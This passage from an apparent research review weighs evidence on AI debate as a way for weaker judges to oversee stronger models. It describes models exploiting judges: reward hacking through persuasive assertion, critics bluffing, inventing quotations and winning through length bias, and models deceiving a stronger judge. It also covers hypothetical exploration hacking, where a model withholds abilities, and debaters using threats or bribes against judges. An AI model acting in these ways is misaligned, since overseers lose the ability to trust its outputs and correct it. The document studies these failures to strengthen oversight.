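F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m),

where h is the number of answers that rightly received the label, f the number that wrongly received it, and m the number that should have received it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If 60% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375 because it never identifies a wrong answer.

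Macro-F1 was higher with debate than with open consultancy by 14.0 percentage points for the larger Qwen pair on code, 14.0 for the Gemini pair on logic and 15.7 for the Opus pair on logic. For the gpt-oss pair and the smaller Qwen pair, both on code, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The experiment could have missed real gains of less than about 3 to 5 points for these two pairs.

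*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics. The table gives the updated macro-F1 scores. "Answer only" means that the judge saw only the proposed solution, and "one critique" means that it also saw the critic's opening assessment.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
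| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

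Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because debate did better than consultancy. But debate did not always improve on showing the judge the answer alone. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 from the answer alone. This judge did worse after consultancy because it was persuaded to agree with wrong answers, and debate only avoided that harm. Full debate clearly outperformed the answer alone in four pairings, including all three of the original successes.

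#### Fewer endorsements of wrong answers

The improvement came mainly from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairs on code and logic, debate cut these approvals by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy (apparently as a share of all verdicts), while the judge rejected correct answers about as often. A critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

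In the published figures for the larger Qwen pair on code, about 74 of every 100 programs were correct. After consultancy, the judge approved about 70 of the correct programs and 16 of the 26 faulty ones. After a debate, it still approved about 70 correct programs, but only 9 faulty ones. If a company had used every approved program, about 19% of them would have been faulty after consultancy, compared with 11% after debate.

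In the Opus pair, by contrast, Opus 4.5 tended to reject many correct solutions when it saw only the answer. Adding a critique raised its approval of correct answers by 33.3 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.5 points. This made it a better judge overall, but a developer worried mainly about sabotage might prefer the judge without critiques, because it approved fewer wrong answers.

#### When does a critic help?

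Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

The successful pairs differed from the failed ones in how much more accurately the critic classified answers than the judge did alone. In the gpt-oss pair on code, the critic was slightly less accurate than the unaided judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points more accurate, so these judges had almost nothing to gain from the critic. Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, even in the pairs where debate failed, so that advantage is not enough by itself.

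Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, to see whether judges checked the critic's claims. In the three successful pairs, judges usually worked through the problem themselves (78% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair and format). The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Instead, it summarised the critic's disagreement without checking whether the critic was right.

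Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could still measure both conditions before relying on debate.

The June update casts doubt on how independently even the successful judges reached their verdicts. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably also harder for the judge, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the judge's behaviour is likely rubber-stamping the critic. The high checking rates don't contradict this, because they cover only correct verdicts.

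In the successful pairs on code and logic, the judge's score also ended up within 3 points of the critic's. This helps if the critic is honest, because a weak judge can gain most of a stronger model's ability to spot errors. But if a critic deliberately approved a sabotaged program, the judge might well approve it too.

#### How robust are the gains?

One critique was about as useful as a full debate. In the successful code and logic pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. A company checking individual answers could therefore save money by using one critique and skipping the rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still be valuable in training.

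Debate's advantage over consultancy depended on the judge and its prompt. When Elasky and colleagues reran the larger Qwen pair on code with a judge as large as the debaters, the advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt cut it to 7.3. With both changes, it was 1.9 points, which chance could explain. Debate's score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, so the gap shrank mainly because consultancy improved. This is roughly what we would expect if the critic supplies an ability that the stronger judge already has. A second consultant, arguing for its own answer, did not provide the same benefit as a critic.

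Julian Michael commented on the June update that macro-F1 can favour a judge that uses both labels evenly over one that usually agrees, even if both are guessing. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results as balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on correct and incorrect answers, for which guessing always scores 50%. The five gains over consultancy remained, ranging from 5.8 to 14.3 points. In ordinary accuracy they were smaller, ranging from 2.5 to 10.9 points.

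Michael also objected that this was not really adversarial debate, since the critic could agree with the proposer and nobody was trying to mislead the judge. He called it a "scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were non-adversarial and said they planned to study competitive versions too. Their results, like those of other experiments with cooperative models, provide little evidence about whether the judge could withstand deception.

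Faulty answer keys can also make debate look much worse than it is. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges appeared to approve wrong programs 90% of the time with debate and 30% of the time with the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark and found problems in 57% of its tasks. In one task, the instructions implied that a list of dates should include both the first and last day, but the test required a list one day shorter. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge approved them, which counted as an error under the answer key.

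The original study left out mathematics because of a related problem. The answer key covers only the final answer, and in one pilot debate that answer was right even though the critic had accepted a crucial step without verifying it. A company using a model for research would usually need the reasoning to be sound too.

### Do people benefit more than AI judges?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human and weaker AI judges on 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. People recruited online made 507 judgments. Participants first chose between a true and a false statement. In the main debate condition, they then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the wider topic, for example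 that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, equivalent to going from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. A gain this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the range of chance. However, the consultancy group started ten points higher, so it is fairer to compare the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%. With groups of this size, that nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. Coin tosses could also plausibly produce 53 correct answers out of 92.

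Other participants read a debate, then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic, and were right 58.4% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that people had revised their wider beliefs, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

AI judges started with much higher scores, probably because their training data included many of the facts. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. All three small open models became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B dropping from 72.3% to 47.5%.

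Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to begin with a true or false belief about each topic. Among judges that began with a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges were told both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so their answers may partly reflect how they resolved that conflict.

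Debate improved people's verdicts more than it improved those of most AI judges, but the commercial models, when using their own knowledge, were still far more accurate than people. In the reading experiment by Khan and colleagues, where neither people nor AI models could already know what the story said, people judged better. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and is less effective at overturning an existing belief. The comparison between human and AI judges therefore depends heavily on what each knows at the start.

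Weak AI models may also be poor stand-ins for human judges. Shah and colleagues warn that a weak model may reason about arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. The gap between two current models may differ from the gap between a person and a superhuman system. UK AISI has called for more tests of oversight protocols with human participants, and for pilot studies to work out how to design those tests.

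### Can a jury do better?

A developer could also ask several judges and combine their verdicts. Carro and colleagues combined human participants' verdicts in groups, weighting each vote by confidence. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, the highest final score of any human protocol they tested. Discussion among participants after the debate did not improve accuracy, leaving it at about 62%.

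For AI judges, voting produced no significant improvement, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to give in to the majority. In three-judge panels that did not need to agree, a judge who alone held the correct view abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong view corrected it 17.7% of the time.

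Panels of different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, and mistaken minorities became more likely to change their minds than correct ones. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different demographic personas, so it isn't clear whether the models or the personas explain the better results.

Different models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, tried ten panels of three drawn from its five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. If K judges each have an error rate e, and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the panel's combined error is proportional to

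e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

Averaging the verdicts of seven judges cuts the variance by about 86% compared with a single judge if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but by only 17% if r is 0.8.

Shared errors are especially dangerous when a debater can look for them. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. According to Carro and colleagues, it also predicts that a larger jury won't help if its members share the same bias, and treats performance on the worst claims a debater could reach as crucial.

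Suppose a judge gets 2% of claims wrong and a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any of 100 claims. If the errors are scattered independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one of those claims will fool the judge. A majority vote of five such judges reduces the chance to below 1% if their errors are unrelated, but leaves it at 87% if they all make the same errors. The debater would also have to know which claims would fool the judges, but a model that had studied its judges might know this.

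Earlier theory had raised similar worries. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes a debater finding a "bug" in the human judge, and adds that threats or bribes could work if the judge believed the debater could carry them out, even if it couldn't. A jury would offer little protection if all its members were susceptible to the same threat. Carro and colleagues assigned fixed statements to their debaters, so they tested average performance rather than this kind of targeted attack.

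### How reliable does the judge have to be?

For routine work, even a modest improvement may make debate worthwhile. If human experts will review every approved program anyway, cutting the share of faulty ones from 19% to 11% saves them time and lets the company get more useful work from its model. The same improvement is much less valuable if one approved program could cause serious harm. In the Qwen experiment, the judge still approved a third of the faulty programs after a debate. If a model submitted five sabotaged programs and each had an independent one-in-three chance of approval, at least one would be approved about 87% of the time. Deliberate sabotage might also be harder to notice than the accidental faults there.

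In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol, Beth Barnes called for researchers to ask whether debate reaches the correct answer "with very high reliability", a more demanding standard than whether it outperforms a baseline by a statistically significant margin. She argues that the significance test requires many examples, so each one has to be shallow and use few resources. She would prefer well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. Irving agreed that the 2020 experiments had held debate to a higher standard of efficacy than some of the later ones.

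None of the results on visible questions comes close to Barnes's standard. Carro and colleagues' human judges reported at least 85% confidence in only 27.6% of their verdicts after a debate, and only 75% of those verdicts were right. A developer who discarded the less confident verdicts could therefore still accept a wrong answer one time in four.

In-depth experiments with a few dozen debates would expose a protocol that fails often, but they could not show that failures are very rare. If a judge made no mistakes on 120 logic puzzles, a developer could be 95% confident only that the judge's error rate on similar puzzles was below about 2.5%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 verdicts without a mistake, all from debates in which a capable opponent was trying to find the judge's weaknesses.

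## Does training on debate make a model more capable without corrupting its judge?

When a company uses debate only to check answers, each of the judge's mistakes affects one answer. In training, a mistake can spread, because wrongly approving an answer makes the model more likely to write similar ones, which the judge will probably approve too. Most experiments use a fixed model as the judge, so training doesn't change the judge itself, but it can shift the model's answers towards the kind the judge gets wrong, until the judge's verdicts no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

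Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early success with debate training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model to argue about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, while training a consultant to persuade it produced no such gain. The trained debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as before. Rebuttals seemed to matter little, since the judge did just as well after a single round of speeches. Because the experimenters told each debater which answer to defend, they could measure whether training helped the judge, but not whether it improved the model's own answers, which is what a developer needs for capability access.

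### How a verdict becomes a reward

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the generator's reward r comes from the judge's votes, and the critic receives 1 − r. The generator gets no other signal of whether its answer was right, so a wrong answer that fools the judge earns the same reward as a correct one.

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose it writes eight answers and the judge accepts a share q of them. The strength of the push towards each accepted answer is then

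√[7(1 − q) / 8q].

The push towards each accepted answer is about 2.5 if the judge accepts only one of the eight, but about 0.5 if it accepts six. Training therefore pushes hardest on difficult questions, where the judge rarely accepts an answer. If the one accepted answer is wrong, the judge's mistake strongly affects what the model learns.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how such mistakes spread. For each kind of worthless answer, they measured how often the model produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two gives the rate at which the model will at first earn rewards for it. For example, if a model writes 256 answers per training step, 1% of them have a particular flaw, and the judge accepts that flaw 80% of the time, the model earns about two undeserved rewards per step. Each undeserved reward makes the flaw more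 common, so the model earns more of them in the next step.

In all 12 of Lyu and colleagues' main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the first flaw to take over was the one with the highest product. In only six was it also the flaw that the judge accepted most often. Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to its safety. On hard questions, the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs, and the other in just one. Lyu and colleagues had put the flaws into the model's earlier training data because their small model hardly ever produced them unprompted. Their runs therefore show how exploitation takes hold, but not how often it would arise by itself.

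When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of their mathematics problems, it exploited the judge sooner. What it learned about pleasing the judge also transferred to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill did. Their explanation is that a judge may have the same weakness on every question, whereas each problem needs its own solution. In a post about the experiment, they conjecture that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something else in the process prevents it. They propose debate as a safeguard, because the critic learns alongside the generator.

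### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

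The experiment compared three ways of rewarding the generator. In the single-player version, the judge read the generator's solution and voted on it without a critique. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The third version replaced the judge with an answer key to give an upper bound on performance. In all three, the model could reason privately before writing. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

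To track the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

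Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 6 of the 26 wrong ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.73. Later in training, 74 solutions are still correct, but the judge accepts 73 of them and 20 of the wrong ones. The average reward has risen from 0.76 to 0.93 even though the model is no better at mathematics, and the judge's MCC has fallen to 0.37.

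In the single-player runs, the reward kept rising, but the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the generator's accuracy improved at first and then declined. The generator had come to rely on confident assertion and other persuasive devices instead of sound mathematics. The judge also checked less, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the MCC held steady for much longer. The generator's accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and stayed there.

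### What does "45% of the gap" mean?

At its best, the generator answered 74.74% of the test problems correctly with debate, 72.63% in the single-player version and 77.30% with the answer key. The answer key therefore improved on the single-player version by 4.67 points, and debate improved on it by 2.11. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

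Out of 1,000 problems, that is about 21 more correct answers than without a critic and 26 fewer than with the answer key.

The percentage is less certain than it looks, because it is a ratio of two small differences. Using the lower end of the 95% interval for debate's peak (73.69%) and leaving the other figures unchanged reduces the share to 23%. The results come from three single-player runs, four debate runs with somewhat different settings, and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, even though attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together.

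### Why does stability matter more than the peak?

Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to find the best moment in each run. A company training a model to do open-ended research would have no answer key, and it couldn't rely on the reward, which keeps rising after the work starts to get worse. Without a critic, it would probably train well past the 72.6% peak. With debate, it could stop almost anywhere after the accuracy levelled off and get roughly the method's best model, so Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Their argument is convincing for runs of this length, but they don't show how long the judge would remain reliable under much more training.

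Other changes to the single-player version did not make it as stable. Kenton and colleagues tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, hoping that a correct one would make the other's faults easier to see, but the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. They also had the generator set out its work in short numbered steps, which should have made it easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner.

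Debate takes more training steps to reach its peak, partly because Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the generator and critic roles stable, and partly because only about half of each batch teaches the generator to solve problems. Learning to criticise may also interfere with learning to solve, since one set of weights has to do both. Separate models would avoid this interference but take twice the memory. After training, the company discards the critic and keeps only the generator's first answer, so using the model takes no extra compute.

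### A weaker judge and an extra round

An overseer may be much further behind the model than Flash Lite was. To simulate a larger gap, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and kept its written evaluation under fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems on its own. They then compared the single-player version, debate with one critique, and debate in which the generator also replied to the critique.

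The weakened judge stayed reliable longest with both a critique and a reply, for less time with only a critique, and for the least time with no critic. The generator's accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, the generator trained by the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained by the normal judge with one critique. In earlier trials, adding a reply had not helped the normal judge, because one critique was already enough to keep it reliable.

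An additional round partly made up for the judge's limitations, which is encouraging for a developer whose overseers are weak. The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and the generator responded with capital letters and accusations. The judge still reached better verdicts after these exchanges, and it focused more on the mathematics when it saw a reply. Nobody knows whether this would hold if the debaters were much better at bluffing.

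### Models instructed to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also trained a generator that was instructed to give a convincing wrong answer. Its accuracy was very low at first, but it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more debates. Its peak accuracy was about the same as that of a generator with normal instructions. The same thing happened without a critic, but the judge was again easier to exploit.

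In another run with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to mislead, by defending wrong answers and attacking correct ones. The generator still reached about the same peak accuracy as in normal debate, although the critic kept inventing errors and the judge became less reliable.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild test. The instruction was a few paragraphs in a prompt, and the reward favoured ignoring it from the first step. One generator revealed its instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A model that had acquired harmful aims during earlier training could keep them while answering mathematics questions correctly, because correct answers wouldn't interfere with those aims. It might also deliberately avoid winning behaviour so that training couldn't reinforce it. The experiment shows that debate rewards can override a prompt,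 but not whether they can change a model's aims.

The rewards overrode good instructions just as easily. The default prompt told the critic to be an honest broker, confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it almost never did, and it behaved the same way as a critic prompted to make the strongest possible attack. Since the critic earns 1 − r, it loses reward by conceding.

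### Why does the critic need a word limit?

In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Winning through the judge's systematic errors is called judge hacking. Accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins every time, every solution gets almost no reward, and the generator can't learn which ones were better.

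The word limits prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues believe that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without some restriction of this kind. They also dislike the limits, since a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. This is a serious drawback for a company worried about sabotage, because a hidden fault in a long program could depend on how several distant parts interact.

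The critic also had trouble convincing the judge of the truth. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Elasky and colleagues had found that debate without training helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers, but here a model with that ability still struggled to bring the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. Either way, the reward misses some of the model's ability to recognise correct answers, which might help explain why debate levelled off below the answer key.

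In their post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the generator's first answer ends up correct. This makes sense if the company discards the critic after training, but it's less satisfactory for control. They suggest that the best way to use debate for control would be to train the model on debate first, then run full debates on some of its answers during use. A critic that attacks nearly every answer would then raise the alarm constantly, and control would depend entirely on the judge's ability to tell which alarms were real.

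### Why do other experiments give different results?

#### Accurate answers with a misled judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. They trained a Qwen3 model to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, and with the weaker judge it outperformed a model trained without a critic. Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

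Both results can be true because training depends on which answers earn more reward than others. Suppose the judge, under the critic's influence, accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still three times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so the proposer still learns to solve the problems. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the proposer would have nothing to learn from, as happened in Kenton and colleagues' trials without word limits.

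A generator that fools the judge does more direct damage than a critic that misleads it. The generator raises the reward for wrong answers, and once persuasive wrong answers get more reward than correct ones, training makes the model worse. When a critic misleads the judge but accuracy still rises, the company gets a good model but can't use the same judge to decide whether to accept a particular answer, because the judge would reject much of the model's best work.

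Kenton and colleagues point to several differences between the two experiments. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems at the start, and the judging was easy. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the length of the model's reasoning, which made the task artificially harder. Their own problems left more room for learning, and their models were more capable. The strict limits on the length of the visible critique probably matter too, given what happened without them. These all changed at once, so nobody can say which was responsible.

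#### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training without changing any weights. It had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, had a weaker judge score every combination, and then calculated what would happen if each side picked its best move from a random sample. In a best-of-n choice from N options, the option ranked r from the bottom wins with probability

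(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

Increasing n in best-of-n selection imitates stronger training, and the researchers can do this separately for each side. For example, the top-scoring solution of 50 has an 18% chance of being chosen in a best-of-10 selection, compared with 2% in a random draw.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best made them less accurate, so even this weak form of training exploited the judge. Adding a critic reversed the effect. Adding a reply to the critic helped further on programming and grid puzzles but did harm on formal proofs in Lean, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better. Selecting the best critiques made no significant difference, so a critic with a good prompt did about as well as an optimised one.

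That seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary trials that a fixed critic was no better than none and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. The two findings may be compatible. The proposer in Arcadia Alignment's experiment chose among ready-made solutions and had no chance to learn what gets past a particular critic. A generator could learn that over thousands of training steps, and the fixed critic would then become one more part of a fixed judge. An improving critic may become necessary only then.

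Arcadia Alignment regards its result as inconclusive. The main experiment covered only 28 problems, and the estimates became noisier as the selection grew stronger, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The critics also had no private reasoning, and they often raised several false objections before finding a real one. Adding more problems would be expensive, since generating every solution, critique and reply cost about $500 per problem.

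Optimising the critic did help on some individual problems, mostly those where a strong critique could name an input on which the program fails. One faulty program used a formula for the average length of a random walk that visits every point of a small network. A weak critique gave the true value for a three-point network as 6, which matched the formula. A stronger critique gave it as 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge rejected the program. The true value is 5, so the judge reached the right verdict by relying on a wrong calculation.

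An outside check would have caught this. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a generator and critic together. The critic had to name one specific fault, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that breaks a program, and a separate validator tested the claim. The critic earned a reward only if the fault was real, so it couldn't win by persuasion. Under these rules, trained critics were more effective than fixed ones. In one test with eight-sentence biographies, the method scored 0.889 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.867 for a method that checked every statement, and made less than a fifth as many checks.

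The comparison suggests that training a critic is more useful when false accusations fail. In ordinary debate, the reward doesn't distinguish a critic that finds more faults from one that bluffs better. But Wu and colleagues' validators relied on Wikipedia or on running code, and much research can't be checked in a comparable way.

#### Prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to stop dishonest models from winning with obfuscated arguments. They used reading comprehension questions and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. More capable models checked the final subclaims. In theory, the estimator should learn to give accurate probabilities, and the prover should learn to find any that are wrong.

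Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly improved in Guan and Hou's experiment. They scored the estimator by the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0), so always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.25. Its scores fluctuated during training, and in a sample debate its probabilities all stayed near 50%. The prover hardly changed from the model they started with, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

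Guan and Hou conclude that models can't learn what the protocol's incentives reward through ordinary training, and that the problem isn't just scale. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports, because they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters and list small models, shallow debates and unreliable checking among their limitations. A prover that can't write a relevant subclaim is far from the capable one the theory assumes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the protocol would work with stronger models.

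#### What accounts for the differences?

| Experiment | Task | Critic | Effect on answers | Effect on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Hard competition mathematics | Trained, at most 150 words | Slightly higher peak, then stable | Reliable for much longer than without a critic |
| Wells and colleagues | Easier competition mathematics | Trained, longer critiques | More accurate | Judge rejects more correct answers |
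| Arcadia Alignment | Code, puzzles, formal proofs | Prompted, or best of several | More accurate with a critic, no clear gain from a better one | Less overfitting to the judge on code and proofs |
| Wu and colleagues | Biographies, code | Trained, with outside checks | More accurate than with a fixed critic | The validator tests claims, not arguments |
| Guan and Hou | Reading comprehension | Estimator instead of a critic | Little learning | Estimator remains inaccurate |

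Much of the disagreement is resolved by measuring the accuracy of the answers separately from the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. Adding a critic generally improved the answers when the models were capable enough to do the task, although extra thinking helped more than debate on formal proofs. The judge's reliability depended more on the rules. The judge stayed reliable when the critic had little room to exploit it, but not when the critic could win through forceful language. Researchers still disagree about the value of training the critic, and the most useful next experiment would compare fixed and trained critics over a full training run, with the same models, problems and word limits.

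### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with known answers, and mathematics favours debate in some ways. Each problem has a definite answer, and the normal judge could solve two-thirds of them without help. A judge deciding whether a research plan is promising has no definite answer to work out, and may find a persuasive bad argument much harder to recognise. But the rule that only the final answer counts also made the judge's job harder in mathematics. A judge who sees that a step is wrong still has to find out whether the final answer is wrong, which can mean solving the problem from scratch, whereas a reviewer can usually reject a research paper for one serious flaw. Debate might therefore lose some advantages on research tasks and gain others, and the mathematics results don't show whether it would work better or worse overall.

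Failures on checkable tasks are easier to interpret. If a judge can be exploited even when it could in principle verify the answer, a developer should expect the same when it can't. Arcadia Alignment chose checkable tasks for this reason, arguing that a protocol that doesn't help on them almost certainly won't help on vaguer ones.

Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a small judge and using a stronger one, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth when there is no answer key to measure progress against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tried a similar arrangement, without debate, on general requests with no single correct answer. Models trained with judges that scored immediately earned higher and higher scores from their own judge but lower ones from the stronger judge, so comparing the two scores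 revealed the problem. Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring did very well with both.

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that these models had learned to deceive the stronger judge too. On a creative-writing test judged by a different AI model that had played no part in the training, one small model won about 90% of its comparisons and ranked above several leading models. Liu and colleagues' models faced no critic, and debate might have prevented the deception. But a company that relied on the stronger judge's scores could not have distinguished deception from real improvement until somebody read the answers.

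## What if the model holds back during debate training?

A model can corrupt debate training by earning reward it doesn't deserve, usually by exploiting the judge. A model working against its developer might also pass up reward it could easily earn.

Suppose a critic is reviewing a paper on a new safety technique. It recognises that the researchers tested the technique on the same data they used to develop it, which makes the results worthless. Pointing this out would win the debate, but the critic objects to the small sample instead and loses. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model tries, so training can't make the critic more likely to raise the better objection if it never raises it. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids highly rewarded behaviour so that training does not reinforce it.

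Training can build on rare successes, but only if some occur. If the critic raises the better objection once in a thousand debates, it will do so about 100 times in 100,000 debates, and each win makes the next attempt more likely. If it does so once in a million debates, there is a 90% chance that the objection never comes up in those 100,000 debates.

This worry is unusual, as Julian Stastny and Buck Shlegeris explain in *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025), published by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Most arguments about misaligned models assume that training makes a model do well on whatever the developer measures. The worry here is that the model deliberately does badly, so anyone who takes the risk seriously has to explain why training would fail to correct this behavior.

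### Inability or withholding?

Exploration hacking limits the developer to the abilities that the model chooses to use. Suppose a trained critic finds 60 of every 100 serious flaws. The developer can't tell from this result whether the critic can recognise only those 60, or can recognise 90 and is choosing a third of them to leave unreported.

A model can also do poorly without holding back, because training may never find a good strategy. Inability is the obvious explanation for why the small prover in Guan and Hou's experiment hardly improved. The same lack of improvement in a company's strongest model would be much harder to interpret. The company's response should depend on the cause, since a weak model may need more training or easier tasks, whereas a model that is withholding its best work needs tighter restrictions.

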